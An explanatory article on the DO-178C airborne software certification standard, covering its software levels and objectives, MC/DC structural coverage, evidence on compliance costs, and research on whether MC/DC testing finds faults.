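# The Cost and Effectiveness of DO-178C: Evidence and Industry Criticism

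## What DO-178C requires

Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers usually follow DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*) to get official approval for onboard software. RTCA, an American organisation that develops technical guidance for aviation, published it in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the same text a few weeks later as ED-12C. The first edition appeared in 1982, a revision in 1985, and DO-178B, a complete rewrite, in December 1992. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee worked on the current edition from March 2005 to November 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this edition as an update of DO-178B, not a substantial revision.

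Neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires manufacturers to use DO-178C. EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), recognises it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the airworthiness rules. A manufacturer may use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the product in question. The FAA's circular, AC 20-115D, is largely harmonised with the European text. Authorities approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

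DO-178C centers on a list of objectives. It suggests activities for meeting each one, and a developer may substitute others if the certification authority agrees. Anyone who claims compliance must still satisfy every objective that applies to the software and keep the plans, requirements, test results and other records that prove it.

### Software levels

The number of objectives that apply depends on how much harm the software could do. Safety engineers determine this beforehand in a separate assessment of the aircraft and its systems, which follows the industry guidelines ARP4754A and ARP4761 rather than DO-178C. For each function, such as flight control or fuel management, they work out what would happen if it stopped working, worked incorrectly or acted when it should not. The worst effect that a software error could contribute to determines the software level.

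| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 69 | 65 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or extra crew workload, possibly injuries | 62 | 57 |
| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or extra crew workload | 26 | 28 |
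| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The DO-178C counts come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, and the DO-178B counts come from Rushby. The number of objectives added at each level varies widely. Moving from Level D to Level C adds 36, because the developer must also document and check the detailed design and the source code. Level B adds seven more: three on compatibility with the target computer, three on whether requirements and code are verifiable, and one on test coverage. Level A adds only two.

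The levels also differ in how many objectives a developer must meet "with independence", meaning that someone other than the author of an item verifies it. At the levels where this rule applies, for instance, the programmer who wrote a piece of code may not also write the tests of its detailed requirements. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a tool vendor's summary of the guidance, adds that a suitable tool can replace the second person, and that the verifier need not work for another company or report to a different manager.

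Published counts of the objectives that require independence disagree. Rapita Systems gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D. Holloway and Graydon, who went through DO-178C objective by objective, identify 13 verification objectives that require independence at Level B. Adding the five quality-assurance objectives described in Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012) gives 18, three fewer than Rapita's count. The only objectives that require independence at Level D are two for quality assurance, again three fewer than Rapita gives. Rapita's counts for Levels A and C are probably also three too high, which would make the correct figures 30 and 5.

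### One requirement, from aircraft to test

As a simplified example of the objectives in practice, suppose an aircraft has an automatic system for putting out fires in the cargo hold. The system requirement is to discharge the extinguisher when the crew have armed the system and either of two smoke detectors signals smoke.

Software engineers first turn this into high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do, including how quickly and with which inputs. They may need to add something the system requirement doesn't cover, such as a rule to ignore very short signals from a detector as electrical noise. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developer has to pass it back to the safety engineers, since a filter that delays the response to smoke might create a hazard. The engineers then develop the software architecture and the low-level requirements, which are detailed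 enough for a programmer to code from directly. In this example, one low-level requirement would be that the discharge command is true when *Armed and (Smoke1 or Smoke2)* is true. The programmer writes source code to match, and a compiler translates it into the object code that runs on the aircraft.

At each step, reviewers check that the new item complies with the one above it, and the developer keeps records that link the two in both directions. These steps establish that the software is correct relative to the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon observe that a developer who follows DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements. The standard relies on the separate safety process to get those requirements right.

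Testers derive every test from a requirement. Some tests cover normal operation, such as checking that the system discharges when it is armed and the first detector senses smoke. Others cover robustness, such as the response to an invalid detector signal. The developer first confirms that every requirement has adequate tests, then performs structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Tools usually measure this by inserting probes into the code, so the developer must also show that the probes have not hidden or introduced an error, typically by running the tests with and without them.

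DO-178C does not accept tests written by reading the code, although that would be an easier way to reach every part of it. If the programmer forgot a required second smoke detector, tests written from the code would omit it too, and they would all pass.

### Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC

DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage, each more demanding than the last. The definitions below follow *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide to DO-178B by engineers from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

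Statement coverage means the tests have executed every statement in the program at least once. Levels A, B and C require it. In the fire example, a single test in which the extinguisher discharges could be enough, because it evaluates the expression and runs the command that follows.

Levels A and B require decision coverage. A decision is an expression that evaluates to true or false, anywhere in the code. The tests must make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and they must use every entry and exit point in the program.

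Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) applies only at Level A. It concerns the conditions within each decision, which are the elementary true-or-false parts joined by operators such as *and* and *or*. In addition to meeting the requirements of decision coverage, the tests must make each condition true at least once and false at least once, and show that each condition independently affects the decision's outcome. The simplest way to show this is with a pair of tests in which one condition changes, all the others stay fixed, and the outcome changes.

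Write the fire example as *A and (B or C)*, where A stands for "armed" and B and C for the two detectors. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so they show that A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

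Decision coverage needs only two tests, such as tests 1 and 2. Both would still pass if the programmer had left out the second detector and written *A and B*. They would even pass if the code were just *A*, in which case the extinguisher would discharge as soon as the crew armed the system. Test 4 exposes the first mistake and test 3 the second. In a real project, the requirements-based tests should already have exercised both detectors, and MC/DC adds a check that they did.

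Three conditions allow eight combinations, so MC/DC leaves half of them untested and can miss an error in that half. If the programmer had written an exclusive *or*, which is true when exactly one detector reports smoke, all four tests would still pass. The system would then fail when both detectors reported smoke, as one would expect them to in a serious fire.

Testing every combination would close that gap, but a decision with *n* independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, whereas MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues set an exercise with 36 conditions, for which testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. MC/DC would need 37 tests.

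Aircraft software does contain expressions this long, but they are rare. The tutorial reproduces a count of the logical expressions in five Level A systems from 1995. Of roughly 20,000 expressions, two had 36 or more conditions, and about 81 per cent had just one. For a decision with a single condition, MC/DC and decision coverage require the same two tests. The extra work at Level A therefore falls on the remaining fifth of the expressions, and most heavily on a few hundred long ones.

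### When coverage falls short

If the tests leave some of the code's structure unexercised, the developer has to find out why. DO-178B listed four possible causes, and DO-178C keeps them with small changes. One is that the tests are inadequate, in which case the testers write more, again from the requirements. Another is that the requirements are incomplete, so the code does something necessary that nobody wrote down. The developer then corrects the requirements and tests the code against them.

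The code may also be there by mistake. DO-178B covered dead code, which can never run. DO-178C widened this to "extraneous code", meaning any code that is present by mistake, whether or not it can run. The developer must remove it, or show that it never reaches the executable program and that procedures will keep it out of later releases. Deactivated code is code the developer included on purpose, perhaps for an option that this aircraft does not use. It may stay if a protection mechanism prevents anyone from switching it on by accident.

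The investigation can also reveal a simple coding error. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a programmer who implements the requirement *A and (B xor C)*, where *xor* is the exclusive *or*, but types B in place of A. Four requirements-based tests all give the expected answer, but the coverage analysis shows that they do not achieve MC/DC on the code as written. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the error.

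### What changed from DO-178B

Much of the research on cost and effectiveness predates DO-178C, so its relevance depends on how much DO-178C differs from DO-178B. According to Pothon, the committee set out to improve DO-178B "without raising the bar". The software levels kept their meaning, testing remained requirements-based, and each level kept its coverage criterion.

The higher counts in the table above come from a few added objectives, five of them at Level A. Two concern parameter data items, which are configuration tables that a developer can change separately from the program. Two come from quality assurance, where the committee wrote out one implicit objective and split another. The fifth explicitly requires developers to verify any object code that a compiler or other tool generates and that can't be traced directly to the source code, a duty that DO-178B had left in its main text.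 At Level D, developers no longer have to submit low-level requirements or source code as evidence, which makes it easier to use bought-in software.

DO-178C also slightly changed the definition of MC/DC. It now explicitly permits masking, a more flexible way of showing a condition's effect that authorities had already accepted in practice under DO-178B. RTCA separately published supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about software), and a document on qualifying software tools.

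Findings about MC/DC under DO-178B should therefore apply almost unchanged to DO-178C. Cost figures should be carried over more cautiously, especially for Level D and for projects that rely heavily on qualified tools or on techniques the supplements cover. A project begun after DO-178C was published may also have followed DO-178B, because EASA still lets a company use its established DO-178B processes for new software if, among other conditions, those processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and have not changed significantly.

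Three questions about the standard remain in dispute. The first is how much compliance costs, and in particular how much MC/DC adds at Level A. The second is whether MC/DC finds faults that less demanding testing would miss. The third and broadest is whether aviation's good safety record is due to the standard or to the caution and experience of the companies that apply it.

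## What compliance costs

Avionics companies publish very little about what they spend on compliance. In the FAA-funded study *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016) tried to find out how much effort goes into writing code alone and reported that manufacturers treat the figure as "a corporate secret". Outsiders therefore lack the numbers they most want, such as hours per thousand lines of code at each software level, and have to rely on a large opinion survey from 1999 and on estimates and project accounts from people who mostly have a stake in the answer.

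### What developers said in 1999

The FAA had received numerous complaints that software approval took too much time and money, so it commissioned an independent team to investigate. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the results of the team's survey, all of which concern DO-178B. No list of aviation software developers existed, so the team could not draw a random sample and instead recruited through American companies it knew to have relevant experience. More than 70 companies registered 416 people, of whom 300 replied and 292 gave usable answers.

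Only respondents with Level A experience, about 60 per cent of the total, answered the questions on MC/DC. Of those who rated its difficulty, 55.5 per cent called it moderately difficult and 23 per cent extremely difficult. On cost, 67.5 per cent chose "substantial" and 7 per cent "nearly prohibitive". Hayhurst and Veerhusen later combined these figures in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, reporting that more than 75 per cent found MC/DC difficult and 74 per cent found its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. The combined figures are accurate but don't show that most people chose the milder of the two answers each time.

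The questionnaire did not define these words as amounts of money, so nobody can calculate costs from the answers. The answers are more useful for comparing activities, especially when combined with responses to a question about how much of each activity the respondent's company would keep if DO-178B did not require it.

| Activity | Cost substantial or worse | Would do the same or almost as much anyway |
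|---|---|---|
| MC/DC (Level A only) | 74% | 24% |
| Tracing requirements | 55% | 66% |
| Independent verification | 48% | 59% |
| Tool qualification | 40% | under 37% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

Slightly different groups answered each question, but the answers for MC/DC and tracing differ widely. Most respondents found tracing expensive, yet two thirds said their companies would do about as much of it if the standard didn't require it, so dropping the requirement would save them little. For MC/DC, 71 per cent said they would do substantially less or none. Of these five activities, MC/DC is the one where the standard most clearly adds to what companies spend.

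Some of the expense came from the way the FAA applied the standard. Of the 52 respondents who had dealt with more than one FAA certification office, 39 had received inconsistent guidance, and 61 per cent of those 39 said it had caused major additional costs. More than half of all respondents also had to update documents near the end of a project when the changes did not affect safety or maintenance.

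### Estimates of the total

In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014), the consultant Vance Hilderman wrote that DO-178B had increased "software certification costs" by 20 to 40 per cent, and that DO-178C can add more in some cases. The paper's abstract doesn't say whether the increase is measured from the 1985 edition or from software built to no aviation standard at all, which would be a very different claim. The estimate is best treated as a rule of thumb from an experienced consultant with a commercial interest. Hilderman is an executive of AFuzion, a company whose package of ready-made DO-178C plans, standards and templates features in Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (2021).

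Airbus has published a figure that is closer to a measurement. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, called verification the heaviest task in developing avionics software, and Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, later put it at about 70 per cent of development costs and rising. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, say that projects can spend "up to seven times more" on verification than on other development work, or nearly 90 per cent of the total. Their source is a NASA call for research proposals, and "up to" makes it an extreme case. The Airbus figure is more credible because it comes from a company describing its own work, although Brahmi and colleagues give no breakdown and were making the case for automation.

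A large share for verification does not mean that the standard adds that much. Airbus would test its flight controls thoroughly under any rules.

### Where the money goes

Brahmi and colleagues describe the traditional Airbus process for Level A, which was mostly manual. Designers wrote low-level requirements for every function in the program, down to each call it made to another function. Reviewers compared every document with the one it came from and checked it for accuracy, consistency and conformance to standards. Testers then worked out inputs and expected results for each function from their own reading of the requirements, and ran the tests on the same type of hardware as the aircraft's. Finally, other engineers reviewed the tests to check that the testers had understood the requirements.

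MC/DC also requires engineers to find inputs that show the effect of each condition. This is easy for the cargo-fire expression, where the tester can set all three conditions directly. In a larger program, a condition may depend on earlier calculations, and a later operation may hide its effect. In Hayhurst and Veerhusen's manual method of checking for this, the engineer redraws each expression as a circuit of logic gates, then works backwards from the output to discard any test whose effect is hidden. They warn that this would be labour-intensive for a whole project. Tools now do much of this checking, and even in 1999 several survey respondents said tools had reduced their costs. But an engineer still has to investigate every gap a tool finds.

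Tools also cost money to qualify. A developer who uses a tool's output in place of a required check must first show that the tool can be trusted for that purpose. At Airbus, each qualification applied to particular settings on a particular kind of computer. The combinations multiplied until the company had to keep obsolete systems available for old projects or pay to move those projects. In the 1999 survey, however, 57 per cent of respondents with experience of tool qualification had found an error in a verification tool while qualifying it.

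Changes also add to the cost. Adding a third smoke detector to the fire system would mean revising the requirements, design, code and tests, updating the links between them, and repeating the reviews and coverage analysis for everything affected. On a large system, a late change to the requirements could mean modifying thousands of tests, according to Heimdahl and colleagues.

Experience makes some compliance work cheaper. Survey respondents from companies with many approvals attributed less cost to quality assurance than those from companies with few, probably because they could use the same staff and procedures on more projects.

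### Which level adds the most

The biggest jump in cost could plausibly come either between Levels D and C or between Levels B and A. The argument for a jump between B and A is based on MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen note that people often blame it for much of the cost of verifying Level A software, and the survey answers suggest the same. Checking object code adds further cost. Among respondents with Level A experience, 57 per cent had traced source code to object code, and three quarters of those said it had led to further verification.

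Level C arguably brings the largest increase in cost. It introduces most of the work Brahmi and colleagues describe and adds 36 objectives to those of Level D, whereas Level A adds only two to those of Level B. Counting objectives is a crude way to measure cost, since one objective can take a day or a year. But the 36 apply to the whole program, while Level A's MC/DC requirement adds work only for the minority of decisions with several conditions. In a case study of satellite software, Dupuy and Leveson also found that MC/DC cost little more than weaker forms of coverage.

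The step from D to C is probably the larger one for a company starting from ordinary commercial practice. A company that already writes detailed requirements and tests every function would notice it much less, and might find MC/DC the bigger burden. This may be why experienced practitioners disagree. Settling the question would require project accounts broken down by level.

### Whether early rigour saves money later

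Supporters of the standard reply that careful early work prevents expensive corrections later. The best evidence in Heimdahl and colleagues comes from Rockwell Collins, an American avionics manufacturer. Its engineers wrote requirements for a flight guidance system in English, built an executable model of the system, and translated the requirements into formal logic. They then used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviours for any that break a stated rule.

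One requirement, which everyone considered settled, was that pressing the heading switch shall select heading mode if it is not already selected. The model checker found two situations in which this failed. Another event with higher priority could arrive at the same moment, or the switch could belong to the backup half of the system, which ignores it. The engineers corrected this requirement and many others. When Rockwell Collins used the same approach on production software, testing found very few faults in the code, and Heimdahl and colleagues report significant savings from avoided rework, though they give no figures.

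This is good evidence that getting requirements right early saves money, but weaker evidence that DO-178B did so, because Rockwell Collins went well beyond the standard's requirements and claimed no certification credit for the extra analysis. Heimdahl and colleagues also polled people in the industry and received 64 usable answers from 490 invitations. Almost half thought that software assurance increased costs, and 57 per cent thought it reduced errors. Both views can be true, and neither establishes whether the savings exceed the expense.

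### Replacing tests with proof

Airbus and Dassault Aviation have tried to reduce the cost of verification by replacing some of it with formal proof. Moy and Ledinot's account of this calls for some caution, because Moy works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, and his co-authors include employees of both manufacturers. However, neither manufacturer used AdaCore's tools in the work described, and Moy and his co-authors openly acknowledge the limits of the savings.

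Airbus has used what it calls unit proof since 2002, including on parts of the critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners. An engineer writes each low-level requirement in formal logic, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it for every possible input. In the cargo-fire example, the proof would fail and expose the mistaken exclusive *or* that four MC/DC tests can miss. The structural coverage requirement no longer applies. Instead, the developer has to justify the assumptions behind the proof, show that the requirements are complete, and look for unintended data flows and extraneous code. Airbus also has to check that the compiler preserves the properties proved about the source code.

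Moy and Ledinot say that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, even with these additional checks, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. They give figures for Dassault but not for Airbus. Dassault's engineers used proof to show that abnormal inputs could not break the flight control software of Falcon business jets, in units of roughly 50,000 lines. Setting up the analysis took about one person-month, the same as the manual analysis it replaced, so Dassault saved nothing on the first release but roughly a person-month on each later one. These savings are relative to manual analysis because Dassault had never used testing for this task.

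Five years later, Brahmi and colleagues gave a less favourable assessment from inside Airbus. They wrote that formal techniques had so far had a limited effect on efficiency, partly because engineers spent so much time preparing inputs for the tools. Airbus was therefore redesigning its whole process around formal requirements, with a target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent while still complying with DO-178C.

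### Generated code and generated tests

The tool vendor Esterel Technologies claimed even larger savings, saying its software could cut development costs by 60 per cent. Of that, 20 points would come from generating code automatically, 30 from eliminating unit tests and 10 from reducing later testing. Heimdahl and colleagues reject this calculation. They think coding accounts for closer to 5 per cent of the cost than 20. They also argue that a model detailed enough to generate code is itself a program, so somebody still has to test either the model or the code against the requirements.

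Other tools can quickly generate tests that achieve MC/DC. Heimdahl's group at the University of Minnesota found that, for most of the systems it studied, such tests were significantly worse at finding faults than the same number of random tests. A tool can satisfy MC/DC with inputs that reach a condition without making a wrong result visible. The group advises reviewers to ask how a developer produced the tests before accepting their coverage. The same advice would apply to tests written by a language model, particularly if it derived the tests from the code, which DO-178C does not accept.

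### Alternatives to DO-178C

The FAA asked Heimdahl and colleagues to look for a cheaper substitute for DO-178B. They compared DO-178B with a general standard for software development, NASA's standard and one for medical devices, and found nothing better. They concluded that DO-178B produced good software at a high price and that there was no evidence for radically changing how the industry applied it. Most of their recommendations were about finding mistakes in requirements earlier. One method they favoured was STPA, a form of hazard analysis that Leveson developed, so the study was not a neutral test of it. DO-178C came out during the research, and the team considered it only towards the end.

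A more ambitious proposal would replace the long list of objectives with three general ones, the Overarching Properties. Daw and Holloway explain them in *From Skepticism to Understanding*. *Intent* means that the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete. *Correctness* means that the system does what the description says under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect on safety. The developer would argue that the product has all three properties, using whatever evidence suits it. An international working group developed the idea from 2015 and published the properties in 2019. Beecher, Holloway and Graydon (2021) hoped that the FAA might eventually issue a circular accepting them for software approval.

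The proposal still appears to be at the research stage. In 2025 Daw and Holloway described case studies exploring it as a basis for new means of compliance, on systems ranging from a drone to an auxiliary power unit. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies it to machine-learning software, which is hard to fit into DO-178C. EASA and the FAA set up a joint task force with industry in 2019 to develop criteria for accepting other standards in place of DO-178C.

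Daw and Holloway expect the Overarching Properties to reduce some costs, particularly for qualifying tools. However, the working group tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but gave up after trials in 2018 exposed deficiencies in the approach. Each developer would therefore have to persuade the authority with its own argument. In 1999, developers were already reporting major costs from FAA offices' differing interpretations of a much more detailed document.

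## Whether MC/DC testing finds faults

Critics in the aviation industry complain that MC/DC is expensive and rarely finds errors. Chilenski, who worked at Boeing, answered them in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)* (2001), a study for the FAA written when DO-178B was in force. He argued that MC/DC is mainly a check on the requirements-based tests. The most common cause of coverage gaps he had seen was an undocumented design decision that should have become a derived requirement with its own tests. Rushby lists three similar purposes: to show that the tests are thorough, that the requirements are detailed, and that the code has no unreachable parts.

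Chilenski illustrates the point with a small program that takes three lengths and reports whether they form a triangle and, if so, what type. The requirements describe the validity check first, so a tester might try one or two impossible triangles and move on. But a programmer may work out the type first and then check validity separately for each type. The code then contains three validity checks, and the tester's impossible triangles may reach only one of them. Coverage analysis shows which checks the tests missed. Chilenski wants testers to respond by improving how they derive tests from requirements.

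If he is right, counting the faults that extra tests find will understate the value of MC/DC, because testers who expect the analysis may write better tests from the start. That benefit is hard to measure, and the experiments below measure fault detection instead.

### Three forms of MC/DC

DO-178B's definition, which Chilenski calls unique-cause MC/DC, allows only one condition to change between the two tests that show its effect. A condition that appears twice, as A does in *(A and B) or (A and C)*, cannot meet this rule because both appearances change together. An intermediate form relaxes the rule only for repeated conditions. Masking MC/DC allows any other conditions to change as long as they cannot influence the outcome.

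In the cargo-fire expression, *A and (B or C)*, a tester could pair two tests. In the first, the system is unarmed and only the second detector signals smoke. In the second, the system is armed and only the first detector signals smoke. All three conditions change, but *B or C* stays true, so only A can have changed the outcome. Three pairs of tests can show the effect of A under the unique-cause form, compared with nine under masking.

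Unique-cause MC/DC needs at least N + 1 tests for an expression with N conditions, but masking MC/DC can need as few as 2√N, rounded up. For the longest expression in Chilenski's data, which had 76 conditions, masking could reduce the minimum from 77 tests to 18. In practice the saving is rare. Most of the 20,256 expressions in his data had a single condition, and among those with up to six conditions, masking allowed fewer than N + 1 tests for only 85. The data, which the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues also uses, came from one supplier's Level A units.

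Masking's main advantage is that it accepts more sets of tests. For expressions with six conditions, an average of about 10 minimal sets satisfied the unique-cause form, compared with about 790 for masking. Tests written from the requirements are therefore more likely to satisfy masking without extra tests, which is why Chilenski recommended it.

### The odds of catching a wrong decision

Chilenski also calculated how likely a set of tests is to expose a mistake in a decision. N conditions have 2ᴺ combinations of true and false. Call this number T. A decision gives an answer, true or false, for each combination, so there are 2^T possible decisions. Running M different tests settles the answer for M combinations and leaves T − M open, which means that 2^(T − M) decisions would pass every test. Only one of them is correct. The probability of detecting a wrong decision is therefore:

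P = 1 − (2^(T − M) − 1) / 2^T

With three conditions, as in the cargo-fire example, T is 8 and there are 256 possible decisions.

| Coverage | Minimum tests | Wrong decisions that would pass | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 1 | 127 | 0.50 |
| Decision | 2 | 63 | 0.75 |
| MC/DC | 4 | 15 | 0.94 |

A serious weakness of the formula, which Chilenski admits, is that it depends only on how many different tests are run, not on which ones. Any four different tests of this expression score 0.94, even the four with the system unarmed, which would reveal almost nothing about the detectors.

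It also treats every wrong decision as equally likely, so each test has about an even chance of exposing the mistake, and four tests miss it about one time in sixteen. Programmers' mistakes are not random in this way. Leaving out a detector, or typing an exclusive *or*, produces a decision that gives the right answer for seven of the eight combinations, so a test is much less likely to expose it.

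Chilenski used mutation testing to get closer to real mistakes. He had no faulty airborne software to study, so he generated expressions, inserted small faults and checked whether each minimal set of MC/DC tests detected them. For expressions with two to four conditions, the tests detected 93 to 95 per cent of the faults. In a partial run with five conditions, they detected 89 to 92 per cent, whereas the formula predicts 98 per cent for the unique-cause form. All three forms of MC/DC performed almost equally well.

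Testing every combination would catch all the planted faults that MC/DC missed, and for most decisions it would not take many more tests. In Chilenski's data, 89 per cent of the expressions with more than one condition had four or fewer. If each test served only one expression, this group would need about 11,500 tests for MC/DC and about 20,800 to cover every combination. The argument that MC/DC saves an impossible amount of testing therefore applies only to long decisions, which are a minority.

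Even testing every combination of true and false conditions can miss a mistake inside a condition. About 32 per cent of the conditions in Chilenski's data were comparisons, such as *altitude > 500*. MC/DC only requires the comparison to be true in one test and false in another, so tests at altitudes of 100 and 1,000 would be enough. Both would still pass if the programmer had typed 600 instead of 500. Chilenski proposed extra tests at the limit and just on either side of it, but did not examine whether they would be worth the cost.

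### Real errors in satellite software

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) looked for errors in the program that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. The program was about 6,000 lines of C, and its failure could have meant losing the satellite. They largely followed the DO-178B procedure, but had to run the tests on a workstation instead of the satellite's own computer. They first tested the program against its specification in a simulator, then used coverage tools to see what those tests had missed, and added tests to achieve MC/DC.

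The specification-based tests found many errors, including a threshold set a thousand times too high. The coverage analysis then showed that much of the error-handling code had never run. This included the code for selecting a backup magnetometer, handling bad sensor data and coping with a clock that jumped backwards.

Most of the added tests passed, but the work exposed several errors. The most important concerned the satellite's four solar paddles. An early version of the program used a single value for all four, 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. A later version used a separate bit for each paddle, which made the value 15 when all four were deployed, but parts of the code still checked for 1. The satellite would have kept using the wrong figures for its inertia after the paddles opened. The simulations had looked normal because the right and wrong figures were so similar. Another test crashed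 the program by selecting an invalid magnetometer value that the code was supposed to handle. A third error would have made the program ignore all its sun sensors if one of them failed permanently.

It is less clear that MC/DC was needed to find the errors. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that decision coverage could have missed, because finding it required testing the second condition in a decision, but they say it would have caused no damage. Decision coverage could also have exposed the paddle error, though they say this is because the decision happened to use *or* instead of *and*. The magnetometer crash was in code that the earlier tests had never run, so even statement coverage would probably have led the testers to it. The study is good evidence for coverage analysis, but it gives only one example of what MC/DC adds to the weaker forms, and that problem was harmless.

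Testers might have found some of the errors without coverage analysis. The first round of tests did not simulate faults on the link between the sensors and the computer, though a thorough set of robustness tests should have. Dupuy and Leveson did not try spending the same time on more robustness tests instead of coverage analysis. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 per cent of the total testing time. Little of this was specific to MC/DC, because only 11 per cent of the decisions had more than one condition. The study covered only one program, so we cannot know how typical these figures are.

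### How the layout of the code changes the result

HETE-2 had so few complex decisions because its programmers used nested *if* statements instead. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2016), Gay, Rajan and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They made two equivalent versions of each of four Rockwell Collins avionics systems. One version split the logic into small steps with at most one logical operator each, and the other combined the steps into longer decisions.

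They explain the problem with a three-input example that has the same form as the cargo-fire expression. Suppose the extinguisher should discharge only when the system is armed and both detectors signal smoke, but the programmer types *or* instead of *and*. In the split version, one line of code sets *Smoke* to *Smoke1 or Smoke2*, and the next sets *Discharge* to *Armed and Smoke*. Four tests achieve MC/DC on both lines:

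| Test | Armed | Smoke1 | Smoke2 | Smoke | Discharge | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | true | true | true | true | true |

All four tests pass. In tests 1 and 2, *Smoke* has the wrong value, but the system is unarmed, so the error never reaches the output. If the programmer writes the same logic on one line, MC/DC requires a test in which the system is armed and only one detector signals smoke. The extinguisher then discharges when it should not, so the test fails.

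Gay and colleagues measured how often this happens in real systems by using a tool to generate tests that reached the maximum possible MC/DC on each version. They planted between 912 and 8,145 faults in each system and counted a fault as found if it changed an output. The figures below are medians.

| System | Tests needed: split | Tests needed: combined | Faults found: split | Faults found: combined | Coverage when the split version's tests run on the combined version |
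|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager 1 | 27 | 450 | 1.5% | 67.8% | 13% |
| Display manager 2 | 69 | 250 | 85.0% | 88.8% | 53% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 68 | 334 | 51.2% | 85.6% | 32% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 28 | 63 | 61.0% | 74.9% | 68% |

Splitting the decisions made MC/DC much easier to achieve but, in three of the systems, much worse at finding faults. This was only partly because the split version needed fewer tests. When the researchers cut the combined version's test sets to the size of the split version's and ran both on the split code, the combined version's tests still found more faults in every system. In the first display manager, they found 25 per cent of the faults, compared with 1.5 per cent for the split version's tests.

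The split version's tests did much better, finding 72 to 95 per cent of the faults, when the researchers checked every internal variable as well as the outputs. The tests had triggered most of the errors, but the effects had disappeared before reaching an output. Checking hundreds of internal variables would be too expensive on most projects.

Programmers often split decisions to make code easier to read, and DO-178C allows it. But splitting also lowers the cost of testing, which Gay and colleagues describe as an incentive to "cheat". They recommend measuring MC/DC on the combined version, whichever version the developer writes. Members of the same group had already reached this conclusion in *On MC/DC and Implementation Structure* (Whalen, Heimdahl and colleagues, 2008).

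These results come from tests that a tool generated to reach coverage. A tester working from the fire system's requirements would try a single detector with the system armed, no matter how the programmer had laid out the code. The experiment is a poor guide, then, to how many faults testing misses on a certified aircraft. But it does show that tests achieving 100 per cent MC/DC can find far fewer faults when the programmer has split the decisions.

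### Comparisons with random tests

Chilenski left open whether MC/DC tests find more faults than the same number of randomly chosen tests. Gay, Staats and colleagues investigated this in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, using the same four Rockwell Collins systems, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They planted 250 faults in each, and also had a set of real faults for the pump.

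On the Rockwell Collins systems, tests generated for condition coverage, decision coverage or MC/DC found up to 40.6 per cent fewer faults than random tests when the researchers checked only the outputs. On the other three systems, these tests matched or beat the random ones but generally found fewer than half of the planted faults. On the pump's real faults, they did up to 93.4 per cent worse than random tests.

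The way the tool generates tests probably explains much of this. It looks for the simplest inputs that meet each coverage goal, so it leaves most of them at zero or false, and each test exercises little beyond one condition. Random inputs vary more, which gives a wrong value more ways to reach an output.

Gay and colleagues also tried using coverage as a check. They generated many random tests, then selected smaller sets that achieved the required coverage. These sets sometimes found more faults than purely random sets of the same size, by up to 13.1 per cent. Using coverage this way is closer to how DO-178C uses it, and is what Chilenski and Miller (1994) recommended for MC/DC in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*. The improvement is modest, and random tests are a poor substitute for tests written by an engineer who understands the requirements. Still,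 it suggests that coverage can help find faults when testers do not aim for it directly.

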